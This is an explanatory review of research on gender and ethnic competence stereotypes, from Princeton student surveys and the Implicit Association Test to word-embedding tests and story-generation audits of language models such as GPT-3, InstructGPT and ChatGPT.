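# Stereotypes about intelligence and skill in language models: evidence on gender and ethnicity

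## Competence stereotypes, and how an association differs from a stated opinion

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generate text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. They learn from a vast amount of human writing, which contains many assumptions about who is clever, who is good at maths and who struggles at school. For about ten years, researchers have measured how many of these assumptions appear in the output of language software, mostly for gender and ethnicity. The results matter outside research because people now use the models to mark essays, screen job applicants and tutor children.

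A competence stereotype is a generalised link between a social group and ability, such as intelligence, skill or school performance. A researcher can test a model for one by asking it directly whether, for example, men are better at physics than women, and recording its stated opinion. The researcher can also set a task that never raises the question and check whether "men" and "physics" still appear together unusually often. That tendency is an association, and it can contradict the model's stated opinion. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025), a survey of this research, gives the example of a model that rejects the premise of "Are men better at leadership?" and then prefers male candidates for a leadership post. Psychologists call such associations implicit bias. Applied to a model, the term describes a pattern in output and does not imply consciousness.

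### Field, ability, achievement and status

Competence stereotypes can concern an academic field ("Is maths for boys or for girls?"), ability ("Who is naturally gifted at maths?"), achievement ("Who does better in maths tests?") or status ("Who holds the well-paid jobs?"). People can answer these questions differently without contradicting themselves. Someone may know that men hold most engineering jobs and still think women are just as good at engineering. A child may believe that girls get better marks because they work harder, but that boys are cleverer. So if a test finds men's names close to words for science, the result shows a link between men and a field, and further evidence is needed to show a link between men and intelligence.

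The size of the stereotype also depends heavily on the subject. *The Development of Children's Gender Stereotypes About STEM and Verbal Abilities* (Miller, Lauer and colleagues, 2024) pooled 98 studies of 145,204 children from 33 nations. It included beliefs about ability and achievement but excluded beliefs about interest or about whom a subject is "for". On average, the children were nearly neutral about maths, leaning towards boys by 0.11 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread). They leaned towards boys by 0.51 for computer science, engineering and physics, and towards girls by 0.46 for reading and writing.

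Miller and colleagues draw on an account in which such beliefs form partly because people see who does which job and infer talent from it. Someone who meets mostly male engineers concludes that men have the aptitude for engineering, and overlooks other causes such as interests, discrimination and childcare.

Reporting a measured average is not stereotyping. Girls outscore boys in reading and writing by about 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations worldwide, according to Miller and colleagues, while average gaps in maths are small or absent. A model that gives those figures when asked is accurate. But the figures are weak evidence about any one child. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen girl outscores a randomly chosen boy between 58 and 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no gap. A model that gives the same essay a lower mark when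 a boy's name is on it is no longer reporting an average, and it is ignoring much better evidence of how well this child writes, which is the essay itself.

### Warmth and competence

In 2002 the psychologists Susan Fiske, Amy Cuddy, Peter Glick and Jun Xu proposed that people judge social groups on two dimensions, warmth (whether the group means well) and competence (whether it can carry out what it intends). People see groups that seem to compete with their own as cold, and groups with high status as competent. Federica Durante and colleagues reviewed data from many countries in 2013 and found that perceived status and perceived competence correlated at about 0.9 on average, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

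Because warmth and competence are separate dimensions, a stereotype can be favourable on one and unfavourable on the other. American survey respondents tend to rate Asian Americans, Jewish people and the rich as competent but cold, and groups seen this way typically provoke envy. The belief that Asian Americans are good at maths fits this pattern, and it restricts people even though it is a compliment. A teacher who holds it may overlook an Asian American student who is falling behind, or credit another's good result to ancestry when it came from work. The accompanying stereotype of coldness can hurt a candidate for a job managing people. A bias test that counts only insults would not detect these harms.

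Comparing groups makes competence stereotypes worse. Charles Judd and colleagues found in 2005 that when people read a profile describing one group as high in warmth, they rated the other group as more competent, and vice versa. Praising one group's kindness can therefore lead people to think another group is more intelligent.

### Eighty years of Princeton students

The longest record of ethnic stereotypes about intelligence comes from Princeton University. In a study published in 1933, Daniel Katz and Kenneth Braly asked 100 students there to choose, from a list of 84 traits, the five most typical of each of ten national and ethnic groups. Forty-seven percent of the students chose "intelligent" for Americans, 46 percent for the English and 45 percent for the Japanese. For Black Americans, 75 percent chose "lazy" and 38 percent chose "ignorant".

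Other researchers repeated the exercise with later Princeton students and published the results in 1951 and 1969. The share choosing "ignorant" for Black Americans fell to 24 percent and then 11 percent. The share choosing "intelligent" for the Japanese dropped to 11 percent after the war and recovered to 20 percent, which suggests that the answers reflected politics as much as anything the students had observed. The share choosing "intelligent" for Jewish people rose from 29 to 37 percent.

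The students' answers may have changed because their beliefs did, or only because they had become less willing to state them. Some students in the 1951 study objected to the task itself. In 2012 Hilary Bergsieker and colleagues published a further round and examined the whole series. They found that over 75 years, students had increasingly left out the dimension on which they had once rated a group badly, while the neutral and positive content stayed much the same. They called this "stereotyping by omission". For example, a group once called friendly and stupid is later called only friendly. This is one good reason not to rely on stated opinions alone to measure stereotypes.

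### The brilliance stereotype in people

The brilliance stereotype is the belief that exceptional intellectual talent is a male trait, which is narrower than the belief that men are more competent. Daniel Storage, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), describes an analysis of student reviews on RateMyProfessors. In every field, students used "brilliant" and "genius" more often for male professors than for female professors, but they used "excellent" and "amazing" equally for both.

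Interest in the idea rose sharply in 2015, when Sarah-Jane Leslie, Andrei Cimpian and colleagues surveyed academics in 30 disciplines about how much success in their field depends on raw talent that can't be taught. Fields where academics put more weight on such talent tended to have a smaller share of women among their new PhDs. Leslie and Cimpian attributed this to a stereotype that women lack such talent, but the survey measured beliefs about fields, so the stereotype was an inference.

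Ginther and Kahn (2015), in *Comment on “Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions across academic disciplines”*, offered mathematics as an alternative explanation. Across 28 of the fields, the share of women correlated at −0.79 with applicants' average score on the quantitative part of the GRE, a graduate admissions test, and at −0.58 with beliefs about talent. When they added quantitative scores, verbal scores and the ratio of the two to the statistical model, the effect of beliefs shrank by two-thirds and was no longer statistically significant.

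The reply was mostly about that ratio. A model that contains two scores and their ratio contains nearly the same information twice, which makes its estimates unstable. Cimpian and Leslie (2015), in *Response to Comment on “Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions across academic disciplines”*, calculated that the standard index of this problem averaged more than 1,100 in their critics' preferred models. Textbooks advise a maximum of 10. In 22 alternative models, beliefs about talent still predicted the share of women. Cimpian and Leslie seem clearly right about the ratio. But Ginther and Kahn had also run a version without it, and beliefs about talent were again not a significant predictor. Cimpian and Leslie's closest equivalent reaches significance, but it weights the fields differently, and with 28 data points such choices affect the result. The correlation probably survives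 a control for maths, but that doesn't establish that the stereotype causes it.

Bian, Leslie and Cimpian tested the stereotype in 2017 with 32 children at each age from 5 to 7. Each child heard about a "really, really smart" person and guessed which of four photographed adults, two men and two women, it was. At 5, boys and girls both favoured their own gender. At 6, boys still did, but girls picked a woman about half the time, as expected by chance.

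In *Boys are smart (and really dull and pretty average)*, Li and Bates (2025) repeated this task with 737 children and added a person described as "really, really slow-minded."

| Sample | Boys choosing a man as smart | Girls choosing a woman as smart | Boys / girls choosing a man as slow-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bian and colleagues, US, age 6 | 65% | 48% | not tested |
| China, about 10 (227 children) | 67% | 64% | 64% / 84% |
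| England, about 8 (100) | 62% | 60% | 69% / 79% |
| UK, about 10 (200) | 68% | 42% | 63% / 73% |
| England, about 8 (210) | 55% | 48% | 75% / 76% |

Only the third of the new samples shows a clear gap between boys and girls. The pooled difference is in the direction Bian and colleagues reported but is not significant (p = 0.088), so these data neither confirm the effect nor rule out a modest one. The slow-minded column is a bigger problem for their account, because children who reliably pick men as the dullest people do not hold a simple belief in male superiority. The children were not just picking men for everything, since they chose a man about half the time for an "average" person. Li and Bates conclude that the photo task is not a valid measure.

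Other studies with children have equally mixed results. *Children Do Not Endorse a “Male = Brilliance” Stereotype* reports two experiments in which Americans aged 6 to 10 judged invented jobs with mostly male or mostly female workers. The children did not link the male-dominated jobs with intelligence; they favoured their own gender. *The acquisition of the gender‐brilliance stereotype* (Zhao, Setoh and colleagues, 2022) describes a study by Jaxon and colleagues in which 6-year-olds picked the man as the smart one when both people were White, but more often picked the woman when both were Black.

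### The Implicit Association Test and its critics

The evidence in adults is more consistent and comes from the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz introduced in 1998. Participants sort words and pictures with two keys, as fast as possible. In one round, male faces and words like "genius" share the left key, while female faces and words for another trait, such as "creative", share the right. In another round, the faces swap sides, so female faces share a key with "genius". Someone who associates men with genius should respond faster in the first round. The score is the difference in average response time between the rounds, divided by how much that person's times vary. A score of zero indicates no association in either direction.

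The score is relative, so fast sorting in the first round might mean that people associate men with genius, or only that they associate women with creativity. Storage, Charlesworth and colleagues (2020), in *Adults and children implicitly associate brilliance with men more than women*, addressed this by varying the comparison trait. Across five studies, 3,618 people took part in 17 IATs with six comparison traits. They associated brilliance with men more strongly than five of those traits, including "funny", which people also tend to see as male. Only "strong" had a stronger link to men. The result held for women as well as men, for children of 9 and 10, and for pictures of Black as well as White people. Zhao and colleagues then found the same association among 731 Chinese Singaporean adults and children. They also warn that the 78-country sample in the earlier work consisted of people who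 knew English and used an American crowdsourcing site.

When asked directly, Storage's participants disagreed that men are more brilliant than women. In one study they even associated "super smart" more with women, according to *Men more likely than women to be seen as brilliant* (2020), a New York University press release. People's associations and stated opinions therefore differed on this stereotype before anyone looked for such a difference in chatbots.

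Researchers have long disagreed about how much to rely on IAT scores. When people take the test twice, their two scores typically correlate at only about 0.5, which is too low to diagnose an individual. The scores correlate even more weakly with behaviour. Greenwald and colleagues put the average correlation at 0.27 in 2009. Frederick Oswald and colleagues, looking only at race and ethnicity in 2013, got about 0.15 and found that the IAT did no better than simple questionnaires. Greenwald, Mahzarin Banaji and Brian Nosek replied that small effects add up when they affect many people, or the same person many times. Keith Payne and colleagues defended the test differently in 2017, arguing that averages for whole regions are stable even where individual scores are not, so the test may measure people's surroundings more than the people themselves.

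Researchers have also questioned what the test measures. Adam Hahn and colleagues found that people predict their own scores fairly accurately, which is hard to reconcile with calling the associations "unconscious". Klaus Rothermund and Dirk Wentura argued that people may sort items partly by which category stands out more.

A language model has no meaningful reaction time, so researchers adapt the logic of reaction-time tests by counting word choices or comparing probabilities. They can also run a test thousands of times, which removes much of the noise. But the objection that associations may not predict behaviour still applies in full. A model that pairs "genius" with "he" in a word-association task may or may not give a girl's essay a lower mark, and only a test with essays can show whether it does.

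### What a model learns from text, and what post-training changes

A model's associations start in pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The training program then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the actual next piece slightly more probable, and repeats this across trillions of pieces. The procedure does not check whether a sentence is true or fair. If reviewers in the training text call male professors brilliant more often than female ones, "he" is more likely than "she" to follow "brilliant", and a model that learns this makes fewer prediction errors.

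After pretraining, developers use post-training to try to make the model helpful and harmless. They train it on sample answers, then have people or other models rate its responses, and adjust it towards the ones that score well. Raters mark down answers that call a group unintelligent, so the model learns to reject that claim. But post-training mostly teaches the model to handle situations that resemble the training examples. An association from pretraining can therefore still affect how the model marks 30 essays, even if it rejects the stereotype when asked directly about women and physics. Post-training can also overcorrect, leaving a model that favours the group stereotyped as less able.

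### How researchers test a stated opinion

The simplest method is to ask the model whether it agrees with a statement such as "Women are worse at science than men." A careful test also includes the reverse statement, because some models tend to agree whatever the content. Researchers must also decide how to count refusals, because a model that declines to answer avoids endorsing the stereotype without necessarily rejecting it.

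The best-known question set is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which Alicia Parrish and colleagues published in 2022. An item in its style might describe a boy and a girl leaving a maths exam and ask which of them is bad at maths. The choices are the boy, the girl, and some form of "not enough information", which is correct because the story doesn't say. If the model picks one of the children anyway, researchers check whether its picks tend to match the stereotype. A second version adds the missing fact, for instance that the boy failed, which makes "the boy" the correct answer. If a model is less accurate when the facts contradict the stereotype than when they match it, the stereotype is overriding the text in some of its answers. Each item also comes with the opposite question, here who is *good* at maths, to detect a model that favours one answer whatever the question.

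BBQ is a fair test of whether a model jumps to conclusions when it has the option not to. But its items name the groups or signal them plainly, and look like a test of bias. In the ambiguous questions, "unknown" is always listed and always correct, so a model that has learned to pick it will score perfectly. A teacher who asks a model to mark a student's work out of ten offers no such option, so the model has to give a number.

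## Word vectors and a century of printed text

The first language software that researchers tested for stereotypes consisted of word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers, typically about 300, that represents one word. Programs such as search engines used these lists as a rough stand-in for meaning. Word vectors could not answer questions, so researchers had no answers to compare with the associations in the vectors.

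Word2vec, a popular method from 2013, starts by giving every word random numbers. It then predicts each word from its neighbours, or the neighbours from the word, across a large body of text, and adjusts the numbers slightly after each attempt to improve the prediction. "Physics" and "chemistry" appear in similar sentences, so they get similar numbers. GloVe, a method from 2014, counts how often pairs of words occur close together and fits the numbers to those counts. Both methods use which words occur near each other, not what a sentence means. *Sexist textbooks*, an analysis of 1,255 school books from 34 countries, gives the example "he went to the doctor". A simple count of words that share a sentence would record this as a link between men and doctors, even though the doctor may be a woman, and word vectors pick up the same kind of noise.

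To compare two words, researchers treat each word's list of numbers as an arrow and measure the angle between the arrows. The cosine of that angle, called cosine similarity, is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Researchers calculate it by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists, adding up the results and dividing that sum by the product of the arrows' lengths.

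### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, used this measure to build a counterpart of the IAT, with similarity between words in place of reaction time. The journal *Science* published the work in 2017. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) needs four sets of words, for example maths words (X), arts words (Y), male words (A) and female words (B). Each maths or arts word *w* first gets a score for how far it leans towards the male words:

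s(w) = average cosine of *w* with the words in A − average cosine of *w* with the words in B

The effect size then compares the two subjects:

d = (average s in X − average s in Y) ÷ standard deviation of s across X and Y together

Suppose each vector had only two numbers and each set contained a single word. Let "he" be (4, 3), "she" (3, 4), "maths" (2, 0) and "poetry" (0, 3). For "he" and "maths", the products add up to 4 × 2 + 3 × 0 = 8. The vectors have lengths 5 and 2, so the cosine is 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8. The cosines for the other pairs are calculated the same way.

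| | Cosine with "he" | Cosine with "she" | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| "maths" | 0.8 | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| "poetry" | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

The difference between the two scores is 0.4 and their standard deviation is 0.2, so d = 2.

That is the highest possible value, and the example reaches it only because each set has one word. If the cosines had been 0.701 and 0.700 instead of 0.8 and 0.6, d would still be 2, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the difference. Real tests use eight or more words per set, which makes the result less extreme. Even so, d measures how cleanly the two sets separate, so it can be large when the difference in cosines is tiny. Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues criticised this step in 2019, and *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites their proof that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

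Caliskan-Islam and colleagues applied the test to GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text, using word lists from earlier IAT studies. Compared with female words, male words were closer to maths than to the arts, with an effect size of 1.06. The effect size was 1.24 for science against the arts and 1.81 for career against family. As a check against chance, the 16 maths and arts words can be split into two sets of eight in 12,870 ways, and only about 1 percent of these give a larger difference than the real split. Vectors from Google News also produced large, significant effects.

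People who took IATs on these three topics had effect sizes of 0.82, 1.47 and 0.72. The vectors' effect size was larger than people's for maths and smaller for science, but Caliskan-Islam and colleagues warn against comparing bias this way, because the standard deviation reflects differences between people in an IAT and differences between words in WEAT.

The science list contains "physics", "NASA" and "Einstein" but no word for ability, so these results provide little evidence about stereotypes of intelligence. The tests on ethnicity measured liking rather than competence. In them, typically White first names were closer to pleasant words than typically Black first names were (1.41).

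A high score can also have several causes. Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024), in *ML-EAT*, split the test into its parts and re-examined the original results. One result, with a score of 1.21, had linked young people's names with pleasantness and old people's names with unpleasantness. Both sets of names were closer to pleasant words, but the young people's names were closer still. Similarly, a score for maths against the arts might come entirely from arts words leaning female. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) points out that WEAT mixes explicit and implicit bias. A claim on a web page that women are bad at maths can push the vectors in the same direction as a page that happens to mention only male mathematicians.

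### Adjectives of intelligence from 1910 to the 1990s

In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) compiled 28 words for ability, including "intelligent", "logical", "brilliant" and "wise", to test for competence stereotypes. They used nine existing sets of word vectors, one per decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, trained on Google Books and a corpus of historical American English. Stanford News puts the Google Books text at more than 130 billion words.

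For each decade, Garg and colleagues averaged the vectors of 20 male words and, separately, those of 20 female words. They then measured the straight-line distance from each adjective's vector to the two averages. The difference between these distances is the adjective's bias score, and a score of zero means the adjective is equally close to both averages. Using cosine similarity instead gives nearly the same results.

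In the 1960s the competence adjectives were much closer to men than to women. From then until the 1990s they moved towards women by an average of 0.005 per decade (p = 0.0036). At that rate, they would be equally close to men and women shortly after 2020. Adjectives for physical appearance showed no significant trend.

The 2020 date is weakly supported because it comes from extending a trend line about three decades beyond four decades of data, and time explains only 7 percent of the variation in the scores. The adjectives came from websites and include odd choices such as "luminous" and "venerable". "Wise" was among the ten most male-linked adjectives in every decade from the 1950s to the 1990s, although Garg and colleagues caution that rankings of single words are noisy. None of the ten most female-linked adjectives of the 1990s is about intellect, and they include "maternal", "emotional"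 and "attractive".

The direction of the trend is easier to believe, because surveys show the same one. *The Cinderella Complex* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) cites 16 American opinion polls from 1946 to 2018 across which belief in women's competence rose. But the vectors are a rough guide to stereotypes about traits. When Garg and colleagues compared their scores for 230 adjectives with people's ratings of how male or female each one seemed, the ratings explained only about a tenth of the variation.

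For ethnicity, Garg and colleagues used 20 surnames per group. This method excluded Black Americans, whose common surnames overlap too much with those of White Americans, so the study does not cover the group with the best-documented stereotype of low intelligence. Garg and colleagues also report no trend in competence adjectives for any ethnic group, but they do show a large change in how American books described Asian people. In the 1910s, the adjectives most linked to Asian surnames, compared with White ones, included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel". By the 1990s, they included "inhibited", "passive" and "sensitive".

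None of the top ten adjectives in any decade means "intelligent", but the stereotype of the clever Asian American does appear in the occupations. In vectors trained on Google News, the ten most Asian-linked occupations included professor, physicist, chemist and engineer, while the Hispanic list included housekeeper, janitor and cashier.

The scores for Chinese surnames also fit the surveys of Princeton students. The surveys recorded how the share of students who applied each of 12 traits to Chinese people changed between 1933 and 1969, and these changes explained 47 percent of the change in the vectors. Twelve traits is a small sample, but this is one of the few checks on whether the vectors follow changes in ethnic stereotypes.

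The adjectives linked with a group can change without the group being viewed more favorably. *Mechanisms upholding the persistence of stigma across 100 years of historical text* applied a similar method to 58 groups. Homeless people were linked with "lonely" and "disorderly" in 1900 and with "careless" and "cruel" in 1950, but the average rating of their top traits barely changed, from −0.10 to −0.11.

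Competence is also hard to measure separately from general approval. The review *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* describes a study in which Benedek Kurdi and colleagues placed 20 social groups on one scale from "dumb" to "smart" and another from "unfriendly" to "friendly". The theory of warmth and competence predicts that the two are unrelated or even opposed. In the vectors, however, groups closer to "smart" tended to be closer to "friendly" too, and the same was true of people's IAT scores. A group's vector may therefore be close to "smart" partly because writers speak well of the group in general.

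### Do the vectors mirror society or distort it?

One defence of these associations is that they only mirror the world. If most nurses are women, text will link nurses with women, and a program that learns this has learned a fact. The evidence for this is good for occupations. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues compared 50 job titles with US labour statistics for 2015 and found a correlation of 0.90 between the share of women in a job and how close its vector was to female words. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan write of "accurate imprints of our historic biases" in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, the version published in *Science*.

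Garg and colleagues found a weaker match between word vectors and the workforce. Across 66 occupations, the gender balance of the workforce explained 50 percent of the variation in the Google News vectors, but only 15 percent in vectors from Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, and 11 percent in vectors from Wikipedia and newswire text. In the Google News vectors, ethnic groups' workforce shares explained 28 percent of the variation for Hispanic Americans and under 7 percent for Asian Americans. Changes over time matched more closely. As women entered more occupations in the second half of the century, occupation words moved closer, on average, to female words.

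In other results, the vectors differed from the actual makeup of the workforce. In every decade, occupations with equal numbers of men and women were closer to male words. This may partly be because writers used "he" for people in general. For 44 occupations, Garg and colleagues also had online workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each job was. When they used the ratings and the real workforce shares together to predict the vectors, the ratings were a significant predictor (p < 0.00001) and the real shares were not (p = 0.203). The two predictors overlap heavily, and 44 jobs are too few to separate their effects cleanly. Still, the vectors seem to match people's beliefs about jobs more closely than the actual shares of men and women in them.

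The vector for "intelligent" cannot be compared with government counts of women, as the one for "engineer" can, because the word expresses a writer's judgement. Test scores are a possible substitute, but the answer would depend on the test. Boys have no general lead at school, so school results give no reason to expect words for intelligence to be closer to men. The trend between 1960 and 1990 came from a change in how writers described women, since women's intelligence did not change in a way that could explain it. The vectors for competence words therefore reflect people's opinions of each other's abilities, which can be wrong for a century.

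Napp (2023), in *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries*, tested whether language mirrors society, using Wikipedia in 82 languages and web text in 75. The tests covered stereotypes about maths, science and careers. These were stronger in richer countries, which is evidence against the expectation that they fade as countries develop. The associations could still reflect something narrower, such as which subjects women study, but that again concerns fields and not ability.

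An accurate association can still be harmful. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues argue that prejudice differs from other learned regularities only in its bad consequences, so no algorithm can identify it from the numbers alone. The link between women and nursing is useful to a historian of work, but it could lead a program that ranks applicants for nursing jobs to put a well-qualified man at the bottom.

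### From fixed vectors to chat models

WEAT assumes every word has one fixed vector. Newer models compute a new vector each time a word appears, so "brilliant" has different vectors in "brilliant physicist" and "brilliant sunshine". *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings* (2023) describes the usual workaround of putting the test words into sentence templates. Chandler May and colleagues did this with neutral sentences in 2019. In 2021 Wei Guo and Aylin Caliskan treated the influence of context as random variation, so that the result would not depend on one choice of sentence.

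Wolfe and colleagues review two weaknesses of these tests. First, in many large models the vectors all point in roughly the same direction, which makes cosine similarity a poor measure. Second, a model's score often does not predict how the model behaves. Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that WEAT scores did not correlate with bias in practical tasks, such as working out whom a pronoun refers to. Closed chat models present a more basic obstacle, because the companies that run them provide text replies but keep the internal vectors private. Researchers therefore began to run association tests through prompts.

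Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*, used both approaches. They analysed the vectors of SBERT, an open model, and prompted ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, to list the characteristics that American culture associates with various groups. They used dictionaries to score each list for direction and representativeness. Direction is whether the competence words are favourable ("smart") or unfavourable ("unintelligent"). Representativeness is how much of the list concerns competence, favourable or not. If a model describes one group as "smart, educated, ambitious" and another as "smart, foreign, religious", the direction is the same, but competence is more representative of the first group.

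The two measures were nearly independent. Across social groups, direction explained 6 percent of the variation in representativeness for competence in ChatGPT and 3 percent in SBERT. In both models, White and Hispanic surnames did not differ significantly in the direction of competence, but competence was less representative of the Hispanic surnames by about one standard deviation or more. An audit that checked only whether the models associated Hispanic surnames with incompetence would have missed this difference. The pattern resembles the Princeton students' "stereotyping by omission".

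Nicolas and Caliskan treat men and women as similar in the direction of warmth in ChatGPT, but the difference was a full standard deviation and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056), which is poor evidence of similarity. Their prompt asked ChatGPT what the culture associates with each group, so a list of stereotypes was a correct answer and does not show that the model would use those stereotypes to judge anyone.

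## Stories about geniuses, star students and struggling students

A model asked for a story has to invent any details the request leaves out, such as the hero's job or the name of the student who needs help. A single choice doesn't prove that the model stereotypes, because many geniuses are men and many girls find maths hard. Researchers therefore have a model write thousands of stories from similar prompts and count how often each detail appears with each group. They don't ask the model what people believe about the groups, so a stereotype in the counts can't be explained as an accurate description of those beliefs.

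### Brilliant men and brilliant women in GPT-3

In *Brilliance Bias in GPT-3* (2022), Shihadeh, Ackerman and colleagues looked for the brilliance stereotype in two OpenAI models. The original GPT-3 could only continue text, so they gave it openings such as "Chloe is super smart", using ten female and ten male names. InstructGPT, which had post-training, could follow instructions, so they asked it for a story about "a man" or "a woman" with the same quality. They used four descriptions with both models: brilliant, a genius, super smart and a brainiac. Each model wrote 800 stories per description, half about men and half about women, for a total of 3,200 per model. The researchers then used software to collect the verbs and adjectives associated with each character, excluding the prompt.

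Shihadeh and colleagues used log-odds ratios to find the words typical of each gender. A word's odds in a set of stories are the number of times it occurs divided by the total count of all other words. The log-odds ratio is the logarithm of the word's odds in one set divided by its odds in another. It is zero if the word is equally common in both sets, positive if the word is more common in the first, and negative if it is more common in the second.

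Suppose the stories about men and the stories about women each contain 10,000 descriptive words. "Invented" occurs 60 times for men and 20 times for women, so its odds are three times as high for men and the log-odds ratio is 1.1. "Dazzling" occurs three times for men and once for women, which also gives 1.1, although a single story could have produced that difference. A method that Burt Monroe and colleagues published in 2008 deals with this in two steps. It adds a little to every count, depending on how common the word is in general, which pulls the scores of rare words towards zero. It then divides each score by its standard error, a measure of how much the score would vary by chance. Leaving out the first step, the result is roughly:

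z = log-odds ratio ÷ √(1/count for men + 1/count for women)

For "invented" z is 4.3, and for "dazzling" it is just under 1. Chance alone rarely produces a z-score above 2 or below −2.

In InstructGPT's stories, the 15 words most typical of men included "created", "invent", "inventing", "invented", "tinkering" and "developed". For women, "invents" ranked 21st, and words about learning, such as "learning" and "graduated", were more typical. "Won" and "aced" were among the top 30 words for men but not for women. GPT-3's top 30 for women included "loves" and "cares", but also "designed". In one sample story from InstructGPT, a female genius is very beautiful and has many suitors but wants only her true love. In the counterpart story, a male genius is a talented but very arrogant inventor.

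The scores for words about intelligence are less clear:

| Word | Model | Score for men | Score for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| "brilliant" | InstructGPT | 0.167 | −0.905 |
| "smart" | InstructGPT | 0.107 | −1.720 |
| "smarter" | InstructGPT | 1.335 | −0.873 |
| "smartest" | InstructGPT | −6.216 | −5.976 |
| "smart" | GPT-3 | 0.526 | −0.793 |
| "decided" | InstructGPT | 4.273 | 0.055 |

Men and women have separate scores, and both can be negative, so the software seems to have compared each gender with all the other people in the stories. Shihadeh and colleagues give no error bars and don't say whether the scores are z-scores, though they probably are. The highest score they quote for men in GPT-3's stories is 6.4, for the possessive "'s". If that were a plain log-odds ratio, the odds of "'s" appearing would be about 600 times as high for men, which is hard to believe for such a common ending.

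If the scores are z-scores, the result for "decided" is solid, but the scores for "brilliant" and "smart" are all within the range that chance produces. "Smartest" is slightly closer to women than to men. Shihadeh and colleagues also point out that the women in InstructGPT's stories hesitate more, since "hesitates" scores 0.715 for them. But "outsmarting" has the same score for women, so the evidence that they outsmart people is just as strong.

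Shihadeh and colleagues also used six published word lists that score verbs and adjectives by what they imply about a person. The power list measures authority over someone else, so "she commanded him" gives power to the woman and "she obeyed him" gives it to the man. The agency list measures control over one's own life, so "decides" would rank above "waits". The other four measure dominance, energy, pleasantness and the writer's attitude, which the researchers call sentiment.

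In both models, men scored higher than women on every list except sentiment, where women scored higher. The results for power and agency fit the stereotype of men as leaders. However, pleasantness and sentiment both measure something close to positivity, and men scored higher on the first and women on the second, so the results do not show that the models described men more favourably overall.

The prompts required every character to be brilliant, so the stories show how the models portrayed brilliant men and women, but not which gender they would have picked for a genius. A prompt for a story about "a genius", with no gender given, would test that directly. Shihadeh and colleagues also conclude that InstructGPT emphasised men's achievements slightly more than GPT-3 did, but either the post-training or the prompts could explain the difference. GPT-3 continued sentences about people with names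 like Peggy and Bob, which suggest age and class as well as gender, while InstructGPT wrote about "a woman" or "a man".

A similar contrast appears when models write reference letters, which people use to judge ability. In 2023 Yixin Wan and colleagues had ChatGPT and Alpaca, an open model, write letters for men and women. ChatGPT used nouns such as "expert" and "integrity" more for men, and "beauty" and "delight" more for women. All of these are compliments, but "expert" gives an employer better evidence of skill than "beauty" or "delight" does.

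### Who needs help in class?

In *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases in Narratives*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues left gender and ethnicity out of their prompts and counted which characters the models invented. They collected 500,000 very short stories between August and November 2023, 100,000 each from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. They posted a first version of the study in April 2024. The latest version, for the EAAMO conference on equity and algorithms, discusses events of July 2025 but covers only the same five models.

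The stories were about school, work, and friends or partners. Each of 15 school subjects had two prompts, one for a story about an American student who does well in the subject and one for a story about an American star student who mentors a struggling one. Each model answered each prompt 1,000 times, which produced 75,000 mentoring stories set in school.

A fine-tuned version of ChatGPT 3.5 then extracted the characters' names and words that indicated gender, such as "she". In a test on 4,600 stories, about 98 percent of the names it extracted were correct.

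Shieh and colleagues linked names to ethnicity using Florida voter records, in which 27.4 million people had stated their own race. Of the people named Maria, 72.3 percent are Latino, so each Maria in a story counts as 0.723 of a Latino character. This method accounts for names that several groups share. The records have no category for Middle Eastern people or Pacific Islanders, so for these groups the researchers used the countries of people with Wikipedia entries. Florida does not perfectly represent the United States, since it has many older residents and a large Cuban community, but each ethnic group's share of its voters is within five percentage points of the national figure.

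The main measure is the subordination ratio:

ratio = group's share of characters in the subordinate role ÷ group's share of characters in the dominant role

In the school stories, the struggling student has the subordinate role and the star student the dominant one. If 20 percent of struggling students and 5 percent of star students were Latino, the ratio of subordinate to dominant portrayals would be 4. A ratio below 1 means that the group appears more often as the star.

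The counts for common names, added up over all five models, show the pattern without any ratio:

| Name | Student who does well | Star who mentors | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 |
| Jamal | 9 | 40 | 211 |
| Amari | 176 | 1,251 | 2 |
| Priya | 0 | 52 | 21 |
| Hiroshi | 0 | 0 | 36 |
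| Ahmed | 0 | 0 | 134 |

The models named the struggling student Maria in about 18 percent of the mentoring stories, and the star student Maria in about 0.5 percent. When the prompt described only a student who does well, with no other student to help, the name Sarah appeared 21 times as often as Maria.

The results for other groups are less uniform. Amari, a typically Black name in the Florida records, belongs to a star student in nearly every mentoring story where it occurs. PaLM 2 produced all of these star students, as well as the ones named Priya. It therefore often made a Black character the star student, which is the opposite of the familiar stereotype.

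The results for Asian characters don't fit the stereotype of the clever Asian student either. Asian boys had a subordination ratio of 7.70 in the school stories, so they made up a much larger share of the struggling students than of the stars. Asian girls had a ratio of 0.45.

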